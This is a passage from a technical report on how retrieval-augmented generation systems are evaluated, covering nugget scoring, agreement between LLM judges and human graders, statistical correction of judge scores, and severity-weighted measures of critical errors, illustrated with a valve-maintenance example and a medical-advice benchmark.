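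### Agreement over systems and over single answers

In 2024, NIST assessors needed about two and a half hours per question to write nuggets by hand and about an hour to edit a model's draft. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a system for generating nuggets, notes that manual writing scales poorly to new topics, but that nuggets generated from the question alone only sometimes match manual ones.

Pradeep and colleagues used GPT-4o both to write the nuggets and to match them to answers, then compared the results with the assessors' scores. They had 45 sets of answers from competing systems to 56 questions from Bing's search logs. They compared the two methods' rankings of the systems using Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs that both methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation.

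The fully automatic method's ranking of whole systems had a tau of 0.89 against the ranking from assessors who had edited a model's draft nuggets, so about 94 percent of pairs came out in the same order. The tau was 0.73, or about 86 percent of pairs, against fully manual nuggets, partly because only 20 questions had them. When the researchers ranked the systems on one question at a time, the average tau dropped to between 0.36 and 0.54, and at the lower end nearly a third of the pairs were in the wrong order. The paper calls the fully automatic method inadequate for debugging individual answers.

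The two results are compatible, because an automatic grader that is too generous on one question and too harsh on the next can still get the average about right. That is accurate enough for choosing between two products, but a safety team needs to find errors in individual answers, such as an omission in an answer about a particular valve.

When assessors edited the nuggets and GPT-4o did only the matching, the average tau on single questions rose from 0.49 to 0.66. Experts' time is evidently better spent deciding what an answer must contain than reading every answer for it, although a tau of 0.66 still means that about one pair in six is in the wrong order.

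The 2025 track used longer questions and newer models. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) again report strong agreement over whole systems and more scatter on single questions. But on the same 22 questions and the same edited nuggets, the best system had a strict vital score of 0.39 when assessors did the matching and 0.48 when GPT-4.1 did. GPT-4.1 gave higher scores than the assessors to all 20 systems that they scored by hand, whereas in 2024 GPT-4o had been stricter than the assessors. A team can't correct for this difference with a fixed adjustment, because its direction changed from one year and model to the next.

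The gap was wider in another TREC 2025 track, on reports written from news in four languages. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system with the best overall score in the mostly human assessment covered 23 percent of the nuggets by that assessment and 50 percent by the automatic one. The tau for whole systems was only 0.55 on nugget coverage. A pass mark of 40 percent, for example, would have failed every system under the mostly human assessment but passed many under the automatic one.

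*Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) compares an automatic judge with human judges on tools that help readers assess news stories. The automatic judge ranked systems much as people did, with a tau of 0.87. It agreed with people on 86.7 percent of individual rubric answers, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.50.

### When the human grader is wrong

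In these comparisons, the assessors' judgments are the standard. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, tested that assumption on the citation check. Assessors and GPT-4o each judged about 11,000 pairs of a sentence and its cited passage. They chose the same label out of three for 56 percent of pairs when the assessors worked alone, and for 72 percent when the assessors could see GPT-4o's label. The 72 percent figure covers different questions, but some of the increase is probably due to anchoring, which also affects reference writers.

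The researchers then had another person judge 537 of the disagreements afresh. Where the original assessor had worked alone, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51 percent of the time and with the assessor 31 percent. Some assessors had overlooked support in the middle or at the end of a passage, and others seem to have relied on what they already knew about the subject. GPT-4o made different mistakes, sometimes ignoring the end of a sentence or giving partial credit to a passage that only shared the sentence's theme.

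The result shows that when a model and an expert grader disagree, the model isn't necessarily wrong. It doesn't show that GPT-4o is the better grader overall, because it comes from one extra judge looking only at disputed cases. For the valve, a second person should recheck disputed claims against the manual before anyone counts them as errors.

### Four scores for the same technical answers

TREC's questions come mostly from general web searches and news. In *Large language models in materials science*, Cho, Osvaldo and colleagues (2026) compared scoring methods on a technical subject, the production of graphene (a form of carbon one atom thick). An expert wrote 20 questions. A lead expert drafted the reference answers from professional knowledge, without access to the document collection, and two others reviewed them until all three agreed. This kept the collection from shaping the reference,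 but an answer could follow the documents faithfully and still miss what the experts had in mind.

Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, answered each question with and without retrieval from 300 papers. Three experts from a panel of nine scored each answer from 0 to 10 without knowing which system had written it. The researchers put three automatic scores on the same scale: the RAGAS toolkit's factual-correctness measure, set to claim recall; BERTScore; and GPT-4o as an LLM judge.

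| Scorer | Mean score | Standard deviation | Gain from retrieval, Gemini | Gain from retrieval, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 6.41 | 1.89 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| RAGAS | 3.76 | 2.38 | 0.52 | 1.03 |
| LLM judge | 6.00 | 2.24 | Negative | Minimal |
| BERTScore | 5.89 | 0.70 | Not stated | Not stated |

BERTScore had a respectable mean but gave good and bad answers nearly the same score. Most of its scores fell between 5.2 and 6.6, a range that contained only 24 percent of the experts' scores. The LLM judge's scores were closest to the experts' overall, but they didn't show the benefit of retrieval, and Gemini even scored higher without it. RAGAS showed almost exactly the same benefit from retrieval as the experts' scores did, but its scores were far lower.

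Cho and colleagues conclude that RAGAS is suitable for comparing systems, but that experts are still needed to decide whether a system is ready for use. Their conclusion about experts is well founded. Their conclusion about comparing systems rests on 20 questions. The scores have a standard deviation of about two points, so an average over 20 questions has a standard error of nearly half a point. Using the same questions for every system reduces the noise, but a match to within 0.03 points is probably partly luck.

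### Gaining score by predicting the nuggets

A score also becomes less informative once the system's developers know what it rewards. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, built a RAG system called Crucible to measure this effect. Crucible first lists the questions a good report should answer, in the same form as TREC's nuggets. It then searches the documents for sentences that answer them and assembles those sentences into a report.

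The test used 19 report requests whose nuggets people had written without help from a language model. When the researchers replaced Crucible's list with those nuggets, its nugget recall rose by 44 to 59 percent. When they also let it discard sentences that failed the judge's prompts, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on every measure, including citation support. The researchers do not consider these gains real. They read two reports on one topic, one from the ordinary system and one from the version with inside knowledge, and could not agree on which contained more relevant facts.

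Many RAG systems now plan an answer by listing the points it should cover. If a similar language model drafted the reference, the two lists will overlap even if no one cheats. Some of that overlap reflects a real strength. A system that has learned to check for isolation and lockout before any maintenance job will do just as well on a pump it has never seen, but a system tuned to the ten claims about this valve will not. Testing on new questions can distinguish the two, since both can score higher on the old ones.

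Dietz and colleagues recommend blinded testing, in which developers submit a system without seeing the nuggets or the judge's prompts. A plant can do the same on a small scale by giving the people who tune the system their own practice questions and having someone else keep the test reference. The reference also has to stay out of the searchable collection, because the system could otherwise retrieve and copy it. An expert can easily put it there by accident by saving the answers in the same shared folder as the manuals. Once the developers have seen the test claims and adjusted the system to fit them, those questions belong with the practice set, and the next test needs new ones.

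## When a language model does the grading, how wrong can the grade be?

Most teams don't have enough expert time to compare every answer with its reference, and many use an LLM judge instead. The judge's prompt contains the question, the reference, the answer and instructions on what to return. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) asks GPT-4o to return 1 if an answer about South Korean fire-safety rules is "factually correct and sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer", and 0 otherwise. *RAGalyst* (Gao, Pham and colleagues, 2025) asks for a score between 0 and 1 with a reason, and applies this method to documents about bridge engineering, cybersecurity and military operations.

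A judge model that is given the reference can grade an answer by comparing the two texts, even if it couldn't have answered the question itself. This works very well for short factual answers. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), the judge agreed with a human annotator on 98.0 percent of answers to questions with one right answer and 99.3 percent of answers to questions with several. A ten-step procedure is harder to grade, and so is any answer whose reference contradicts what the judge model learned in training.

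### When the reference contradicts the judge's training

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether judges follow a false reference answer. They took questions from four public sets: NQ-Open, PopQA, SciQ (science questions) and FreshQA (facts that change at different speeds). They then replaced each question's reference answer with a wrong one. A "random swap" used another answer of the same type from the same set. For a question about the best goalkeeper, for example, it replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. A "plausible swap" used a believable wrong answer supplied by GPT-5, which for the same question was the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann.

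The researchers then generated one sentence-long answer to match each reference, and people checked the results. Thirteen judges graded both answers against both references. A judge that does its job accepts the answer that matches the reference in view and rejects the other, whichever reference is true. These are some of the results on SciQ, as the percentage of right verdicts with the original reference and with the swapped one:

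| Judge | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 95.3 | 99.4 → 98.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 → 85.2 | 99.2 → 95.7 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 → 49.8 | 99.1 → 77.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 → 49.3 | 91.7 → 72.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 → 36.2 | 92.0 → 78.8 |

GPT-4o scored about 50 percent, the same as a judge that rejected every answer. The judges lost the most points on answers that matched the swapped reference, which they often rejected despite the match. Llama-3.3-70B scored below 50 percent, so it must also have accepted more than a quarter of the answers that contradicted the reference. On the other three question sets, GPT-4o lost between 27 and 37 points under random swaps, and GPT-5 never lost more than 3.

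The judges could follow the instructions. When Lee, Hwang and colleagues used the judge's own wrong answer to the question as the replacement, the loss nearly disappeared. The loss was larger when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. These results suggest that the judges were relying on what they had learned in training.

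Larger models were no better, and some were worse than smaller ones from the same family. Prompting helped only partly. A more explicit instruction cut GPT-4o's loss on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step raised the loss to 66.2 points under random swaps but reduced it under plausible ones. The two reasoning models in the table did much better, and all thirteen judges date from 2025 or earlier. The best current models may therefore have little trouble with short answers like these, but a team that uses a cheap or older judge can't assume the same.

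Lee, Hwang and colleagues argue that a judge's job is to grade against the reference it has, even if that reference seems wrong, as when it names Joyce John II as a goalkeeper. Answer keys do contain errors, and a judge that rejects such a reference might catch some of them, but if it overrides the reference silently, the errors stay hidden. It would be better to have the judge grade against the reference and flag possible errors separately.

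The problem matters in practice for technical documents because people consult a manual or a code partly to learn where it differs from common knowledge. Chae and colleagues note that South Korea split its fire-safety code into two new codes in 2022, and that models such as GPT-4o often reproduce the obsolete standards. A judge model with the same outdated knowledge could mark down an answer that quotes the new codes correctly.

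In the valve example, a judge will probably grade the torque of 85 N·m correctly, because no model has learned a torque for a fictitious valve. The judge is more likely to misgrade the seal. If most public manuals for similar valves recommend nitrile, it might reject the correct fluorocarbon seal and accept answer C. A team can test its own judge by swapping the seal in the reference to nitrile for one run and confirming that answer C now passes and the originally correct answer fails.

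### How often judges agree with people

To check their judge, Chae and colleagues compared its grades with those of two of the paper's authors, on answers that GPT-4o had also written:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The language model judge and the human raters agreed on 88.3 percent of the answers, but accuracy was 62.1 percent by the judge's grades and 72.0 percent by the raters'. The judge tended to reject answers that gave more detail than a brief official answer. It rarely passed wrong answers, but some of those it did pass were generic and left out a necessary name. The two raters were not lawyers, but they had the official answer and the relevant rules to check against, and their agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.88.

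A judge for climate finance was stricter still. Mankour, Chafai and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Finance Bench*, wrote 330 questions about 33 companies' climate reports, and analysts prepared the reference answers. Human annotators and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then graded the same 330 RAG answers:

| | Judge: correct | Judge: incomplete | Judge: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: correct (174) | 120 | 36 | 18 |
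| People: incomplete (63) | 14 | 24 | 25 |
| People: incorrect (93) | 4 | 6 | 83 |

The judge and the human graders gave the same grade to 227 answers, or 69 percent, for a kappa of 0.51. The judge marked 41.8 percent of the answers correct, while people marked 52.7 percent correct. Mankour and colleagues welcome this strictness because it keeps the benchmark from overstating the models' performance. However, the judge was also one of the seven models tested, and it ranked first. Lee, Hwang and colleagues cite research showing that judges can favour their own output, so a different model would have been a safer choice.

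Agreement on a finer scale is harder to summarise. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues, 2025) compared six judges with human raters at the legal research service Bloomberg Law, on a scale from 1 to 4. GPT-4o gave the same rating as the humans 56 percent of the time. Its kappa was 0.35 and its Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70, mainly because this version of kappa treats all disagreements alike, while alpha counts near misses as smaller disagreements. The choice of measure can even change which judge looks better. Prometheus2-8x7B had a higher alpha than LLaMA2-70B (0.43 against 0.32), but LLaMA2-70B ranked the items more like the humans did.

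In some studies, experts say whether they accept the judge's grade. For *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance*, Thomas, Shum and colleagues (2026) showed two experts 100 scores that Gemini 2.5 Flash had given to answers about shipping dangerous goods. One expert accepted 74 percent of the scores and the other accepted 71 percent. The paper presents this as strong support for the judge, but each expert did not accept more than a quarter of the scores, even after seeing the judge's reasoning. The percentages also don't separate scores that were too high from scores that were too low, which have very different consequences in a safety test.

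Small language models struggle to judge text containing numbers and jargon. In *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*, Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues compared model judges with human experts on sentences for daily oil-drilling reports. In one example, the reference describes work between 6,213 and 6,401 feet, but the generated sentence puts it between 6,250 and 6,350. Only models with at least 70 billion parameters handled such details well. A rubric of eight weighted criteria helped large judges but made small ones less reliable, because the small ones misapplied the weights. The researchers recommend having the judge score each criterion and using ordinary software to calculate the total.

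The best language model judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. The top judges in *Judge's Verdict* (2025) had kappas between 0.781 and 0.816, compared with a human average of 0.801. Agreement is worse on long legal writing. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that automatic grades on a Polish procurement-law exam differed substantially from the human examiners' grades. These results can't replace a check on the team's own documents.

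### Omissions again

In the climate finance table, the judge passed 4 of the 93 incorrect answers (4 percent) and 14 of the 63 incomplete ones (22 percent). It was about five times as likely to pass an incomplete answer as an incorrect one, which matters for safety.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, found a similar weakness with planted errors. They had GPT-4o write a good answer to each question and a second answer with one flaw, such as an invented fact, a reversed argument or a missing qualification. Seven judges then picked the answer they rated better. On a subset of 245 hard items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy, 89.7 percent, but scored only 59.2 percent on omissions, where guessing would give 50. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lower overall, at 80.5 percent, but 11 points higher on omissions.

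The selection favored hard items, since at least one judge had got each of them wrong. Li and colleagues therefore built another 139 items without looking at the judges' errors. On these, the two judges best at spotting omissions ranked in the bottom three overall. The judges had no reference to compare with, and a list of required claims should make omissions much easier to find. Still, a judge's overall accuracy is evidently a poor guide to whether it would notice a missing lockout.

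A judge may also notice an omission and still give the answer a middling score. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar-exam answer that reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decided the case. One examiner gave it 1 point for that reason, while two others gave it 7 and 8. Three LLM judges all noted the missing section and gave the answer 5.5, 6 and 5.5. Their close agreement hides how seriously the examiners disagreed. An answer that omits the lockout could be scored the same way, which is another reason to grade claim by claim.

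### From the judge's score to the true one

If a judge only passes or fails answers, two rates describe its mistakes. The acceptance rate, q1 (often called sensitivity), is the share of correct answers that it accepts. The detection rate, q0 (often called specificity), is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The fire-safety judge has a q1 of 61.2 ÷ 72.0 = 0.85 and a q0 of 27.1 ÷ 28.0 = 0.97. If incomplete answers count as wrong, the climate finance judge has a q1 of 120 ÷ 174 = 0.69 and a q0 of 138 ÷ 156 = 0.88.

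Anyone who knows these rates can work back from the judge's score to the true accuracy. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Let θ be the true share of correct answers and p the share that the judge accepts. The judge accepts correct answers at the rate q1 and wrong ones at the rate 1 − q0, so on average

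E[p] = θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0) = (q0 + q1 − 1)θ + (1 − q0)

Putting the observed p in place of its average and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) ÷ (q0 + q1 − 1)

The raw score can be too high or too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues consider a judge that correctly rejects 70 percent of wrong answers (q0 = 0.7) and correctly accepts 90 percent of right ones (q1 = 0.9). They show that its score is too high when the system's true accuracy is below 75 percent, because there are many wrong answers for the judge to accept by mistake. Above 75 percent the score is too low, because more of the judge's mistakes are rejections of correct answers.

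Suppose the plant's RAG system answers a large set of questions and the judge accepts 96 percent of the answers. If q1 is 0.97 and q0 is 0.90, then

θ = (0.96 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.86 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 0.989

Out of 1,000 answers, the judge rejected 40, or 4 percent, but about 30 of those were correct. About 1.1 percent of the answers are actually wrong.

If q1 is 0.95 instead, the formula gives 0.86 ÷ 0.85, or 1.01, which is impossible for a share. A judge with that acceptance rate would reject 5 percent of a perfect system's answers, but this judge rejected only 4 percent. A two-point difference in q1 moves the estimate from about eleven errors per thousand answers to below zero.

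### The calibration sample

To estimate q1 and q0, people have to grade a sample of answers that the judge has also graded. The size of this calibration sample limits how accurate the correction can be. If the judge accepts 97 of 100 answers that people call correct, the standard error of q1 is about 1.7 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 0.97 from 0.95.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues give an example of a much weaker judge, with a q0 of 0.7 and a q1 of 0.9, that accepts 30 percent of the answers in a very large test. Getting a confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide then takes about 200 human labels, split evenly between correct and wrong answers. They suggest labelling about ten answers of each kind first, then using the remaining labels on whichever kind adds more uncertainty.

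For the valve system, nearly all the uncertainty comes from q1, because nearly all the answers are correct. To get a standard error of 0.3 points on the corrected accuracy, the team would have to label about 4,200 correct answers. Experts could reach the same precision without the judge by grading a random sample of about 1,300 answers. The correction is therefore most useful when errors are common, and can require more expert labeling than it saves when they are rare.

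If 1 percent of answers are wrong, a team has to label about 1,000 answers to find ten wrong ones, which is too few to estimate q0. The team can instead plant errors by changing a number, deleting a step or quoting an old revision. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, though, so the estimate of q0 could be too high. Labelling only the answers that the judge rejected takes less work, but it misses the wrong answers that the judge accepted.

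The sample also has to resemble the answers in the test. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) compared judges with human labels on humanitarian situation reports. One judge's agreement with the human labels (kappa) was 0.762 on reports written by professionals and 0.470 on reports written by machines. These figures are rough, since there were 50 items of each kind, but a team that calibrated this judge on its engineers' writing would probably trust it too much on the system's answers.

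### When the correction makes things worse

The denominator of the formula, q0 + q1 − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies what happens when J is small. Dividing by J multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1/J², which is about 1.5 for the fire-safety judge and 3 for the climate finance judge. When J is low enough, the corrected figure can be further from the truth, on average, than the raw one.

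Fiedler found that J can be very low in practice. Two judges graded two models' answers to exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. J ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 on mathematics. On biology, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's, and the confidence interval for the lower figure included zero. A J of 0.09 multiplies the variance by more than a hundred.

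The gap between the two models also makes it risky to calibrate a judge on one model and reuse the rates for the next. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that reusing the rates works if the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct. In Fiedler's biology case, the verdict clearly depended on more than that, and a comparison using shared rates ranked the less accurate model first with high confidence.

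The same thing could happen if the plant switches to a new model that is exactly as accurate as the old one but writes longer answers. Suppose the judge accepts only 94 percent of the new model's correct answers, instead of 97 percent. The raw score drops to 93.0 percent. With the old rates, the formula gives a corrected score of 95.4 percent, so the new model appears to make about four times as many errors as the old one.

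Fiedler gets steadier results from a method called PPI++, which takes the share of correct answers in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it by part of the difference between the judge's acceptance rates on the whole test and on that sample. The method needs fresh labels for every model. Lee, Zeng and colleagues object that methods of this kind can be biased when the sample differs from the test. A plant with one system can avoid both problems by labelling a random sample of that system's test answers, and labelling a new sample when the model changes.

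An overall correction doesn't show which questions the judge gets wrong. In the swapped-reference study, q1 fell sharply on exactly the questions where the reference contradicted the judge's training. If a plant's manual departs from common practice on one question in twenty, the average q1 could look good even if the judge rejects most correct answers to those questions. The calibration sample should include enough of those questions to check them separately.

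### When errors are rare

A judge can also screen individual answers, so that a person reads only the ones it rejects. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 answers are wrong, and the judge detects 90 percent of the wrong answers and falsely rejects 5 percent of the correct ones:

| | Judge rejects | Judge accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Correct answers | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
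| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The judge grades about 95 percent of all answers correctly, but only 90 of the 585 answers it rejects, or about 15 percent, are wrong. With the error rates of the fire-safety judge, which rejects 15 percent of correct answers, only about 6 percent of the rejected answers would be wrong.

The screening is still useful. An expert who reads 585 answers instead of 10,000 finds 90 of the 100 errors, and the error rate is about 0.1 percent among the accepted answers, compared with 1 percent among all answers. But it is difficult for the expert to keep reading carefully after a long run of false alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the judge could falsely reject only about 0.9 percent of correct answers. A second check on the rejected answers could remove some of the false alarms, but it would not catch the ten errors that the judge accepted. If the judge is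 weaker on omissions than on wrong numbers, answers like A will be overrepresented among those ten.

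## What counts as a critical error, and how is it measured?

The screening judge passed ten wrong answers. Accuracy would be the same whether all ten recommended the wrong cleaning cloth, which would do little harm, or one of them left out a lockout, which could kill someone.

### Equal error rates, unequal harm

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) compared the severity of errors made by 21 open-weight models. The models answered factual questions, many of them deliberately hard, in eight fields. LLM judges scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (largely invented, such as a court case that never took place). A score of 2 means a substantive mistake, such as the wrong year for a major event, and a 3 means the answer's central claim is wrong.

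Qwen3-Next-80B and Llama-3.1-8B made errors on similar shares of the questions, 59.2 and 60.7 percent. But Llama's rate of errors of severity 3 or higher was about three times Qwen's, at 9,750 per million questions compared with 3,252. These rates are extrapolated from about 4,000 questions per model, on which Llama made about 39 such errors and Qwen about 13, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

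Wang's main measure is a slope borrowed from the study of earthquakes. If *N* is the number of errors of at least severity *m*, then

log₁₀ *N* = *a* − *bm*

and a small *b* means that errors thin out slowly as severity rises. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both had an error rate of about 59 percent, but their slopes were 0.655 and 1.122, which suggests that DeepSeek's errors are more dangerous. Yet each would make about 4,260 errors of severity 3 or higher per million questions. The ranking of models by slope also fell apart when Wang merged the nine levels of the scale into five. For a safety decision, the plain count of severe errors is easier to interpret and harder to misread.

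*Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026) applies the same idea to software that reads scanned pages, where testers usually report the share of wrong characters. It rates each error by how much the error hinders a reader from noticing and correcting it. A garbled word gets a low rating because the context reveals the error, while errors that leave no signal get the highest rating. By that standard, giving 58 N·m in place of 85 is a bad error whatever the pipe carries, because 58 looks like an ordinary torque.

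### Fixing the scale before the test

Safety engineers have long used severity scales. A briefing from NDIA, an American defence-industry association, reproduces the one in the US military's system safety standard. A "catastrophic" mishap could cause death, permanent total disability or a loss of more than $10 million. A "critical" one could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital or cost more than $1 million. An answer that could lead to either kind of mishap would contain a critical error in the sense used here.

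The same type of error can be harmless in one context and fatal in another. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of bleomycin, a cancer drug. Years after treatment, the high oxygen levels routinely used under general anaesthesia can still cause fatal lung damage. A summary of a patient's record can safely omit many old prescriptions, but it must include bleomycin. Experts therefore have to rate individual claims in context, because a label like "omission" or "wrong number" doesn't show how much harm an error could cause.

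Suppose the valve's pipe carries cooling water under pressure. For each claim in the reference, the experts ask what could happen if an answer left it out or got it wrong. They rate isolation and venting (claims 1 and 2) as severe, because a pressurised line could seriously injure the technician. The seal material, the arrow, the torque and the leak test (claims 7 to 10) are moderate, since a mistake there could cause a leak and a shutdown. Claims 3 to 5 are mild, and the lint-free cloth remains optional.

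*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) also recommends that medical testers set the safety requirements before anyone sees a response. If the testers change a scoring rule after seeing some answers, they should keep the original ratings, rescore every affected answer, and try the new rule on fresh material. The rubric is only a proposal, and its reliability is still unknown.

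### Failing an answer or weighting its errors

The simplest measure using these ratings is the severity of an answer's worst error. Answer A is rated severe because it omits the lockout, and Answer B is rated moderate because it gives the wrong torque.

A stricter approach is to fail any answer that contains even one critical error. Jiang and colleagues use a flag of this kind, which "cannot be cancelled by strong performance in other domains". If only severe errors count as critical, answer A fails and answer B passes, so an answer can pass without being correct.

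The third method keeps precision and recall but gives each claim a weight:

- Weighted recall = weight of the reference claims that the answer contains ÷ weight of all reference claims.
- Weighted precision = weight of the answer's correct claims ÷ weight of all the answer's claims.

Each wrong claim is weighted by the harm it could do. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses weights of 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe harm. With these weights, the nine required valve claims total 2 × 24 + 4 × 8 + 3 × 1 = 83 points. Answer A loses the 24 points for the lockout, so its weighted recall is 59/83, or 0.71. Answer B loses only 8 points, but the loss lowers both its precision and its recall.

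If the pipe carries hot acid instead of water, the experts might raise the torque from moderate to severe. With every other rating unchanged, the results are:

| | A, water | B, water | A, acid | B, acid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted F1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Worst error | Severe | Moderate | Severe | Severe |
| One-critical-error rule | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Weighted precision | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
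| Weighted recall | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

When the pipe carries water, weighting ranks the answers correctly, unlike the unweighted F1. When it carries acid, A again scores higher because B's single mistake counts twice, even though following either answer could badly injure someone. Jiang and colleagues advise raters to log each underlying error only once, even if it lowers several scores, and a count of critical errors should follow the same rule.

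The weights are hard to justify. In the water case, A falls below B only if a severe claim weighs at least about 1.8 times as much as a moderate one. *Preliminary Stage*, a guide to the translation-quality framework MQM, gives default multipliers of 0, 1, 5 and 25 for neutral, minor, major and severe errors. These would also put B ahead. Wu and colleagues chose 1, 8 and 24 because nearby weights gave almost the same ranking of models. A stable ranking is a sensible reason to choose those weights, but it doesn't show that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

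Averaging can hide a critical error even after weighting. If 99 answers are perfect and the hundredth is answer A, the mean weighted F1 is 0.998. A weighted score is useful for comparing two versions of a system, but the number of failed answers should appear next to it.

That number also has a weakness, because longer procedures fail more often. If a system gets each critical claim right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, an answer with two critical claims passes 98 percent of the time and one with ten passes only 90 percent. Two tests with different procedures can therefore give very different failure rates for the same system, so a report should include the number of critical claims in each question. Even if none of a few dozen answers fail, the true failure rate could still be several percent.

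### NOHARM: harm from following the advice

Counting omissions like the missing lockout requires a reference. Clegg and colleagues write that the only way so far to find missing information is to compare the output with the source by hand. They add that most reports of LLM judges doing well in safety-critical settings involve classification, where there is nothing to omit.

Wu and colleagues did much of this hand comparison in advance. Their benchmark, NOHARM, first appeared in 2025 and has since grown. It uses written consultations in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist for advice about a patient. The researchers selected and disguised 100 real cases from Stanford, ten from each of ten specialties. Specialists then chose ten changes to each case that should not affect the right advice, such as an extra item of medical history. This added 1,000 variants.

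For each case, eight language models proposed good and bad actions, 17,278 in total. Physicians merged the duplicates into 4,249 distinct actions, such as ordering a particular test or starting a drug at a given dose. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action, giving 12,747 ratings. The reference therefore lists harmful actions as well as required ones, so a grader can recognise a dangerous addition without judging it on the spot.

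The scale runs from 1 to 9. Scores of 7, 8 and 9 mean that the doctor should take the action, and that omitting it could cause mild, moderate or severe harm, respectively. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 mean that the doctor should not take the action, and that taking it could cause mild, moderate or severe harm, respectively. Scores from 4 to 6 are equivocal. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe; otherwise it drops to moderate.

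An LLM judge matched each system's free-text advice to the list. On 1,410 labels, it agreed with physicians with a kappa of 0.80, compared with 0.78 between physicians. The main results cover 20 language models and four commercial RAG tools made for clinicians:

- Depending on the system, between 2.9 and 24.6 percent of cases had a potentially severe error.
- Omissions made up more than 80 percent of the severe errors.
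- The four RAG tools had the lowest rates, with no statistically significant differences among them.
- A hypothetical doctor who did nothing at all would have risked severe harm in 37 percent of cases.

Every system did better than the "do nothing" comparator, so refusing to use any of them also has a downside if no specialist is available. But doing nothing omits every required action, which means that a severe omission was possible in only 37 percent of the cases. Compared with that maximum, 24.6 percent is a very poor result, and even 2.9 percent is less reassuring.

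The RAG tools' success is encouraging but doesn't prove that retrieval was the cause. The products probably also come with carefully written instructions for medical use, which may have helped. Asking for a complete answer raised the general models' scores but lowered the RAG tools' scores, which fits that explanation.

Wu and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as rates of actual patient harm. The judge was strict and often scored an action as missing if the advice only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might add without being told. The figures describe what could happen if a doctor followed the advice exactly and added nothing.

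### What physicians left out of the AI's advice

Doctors both add things and leave things out. In a randomised study, Wu and colleagues gave 101 generalist physicians six NOHARM cases each: two with conventional resources and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 through a chat window, and two with any resource they liked. The same judge scored the resulting 606 written plans against the same reference.

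Physicians scored higher when AI was available than when it wasn't. Those who used it scored even higher, but they chose to use it, so they may have differed in other ways. Even with help, the physicians scored below many of the AI systems working alone.

The chat records suggest why. In the 222 cases where a physician consulted GPT-5.4, the physician sent an average of only 1.8 messages. GPT-5.4 often recommended appropriate actions that the physician left out of the plan. If the physicians had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4. The combined plans are hypothetical, and the rubric rewards thoroughness that a busy doctor might reasonably cut, but the result shows that the physicians and GPT-5.4 made different mistakes.

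A technician at the plant could skip the lockout even if the system states it correctly, and scoring the system's text wouldn't reveal this. To check for it, the team could have a few technicians read the answer and write down the steps they would take, then score those steps against the reference.

### When the rubric excuses an omission

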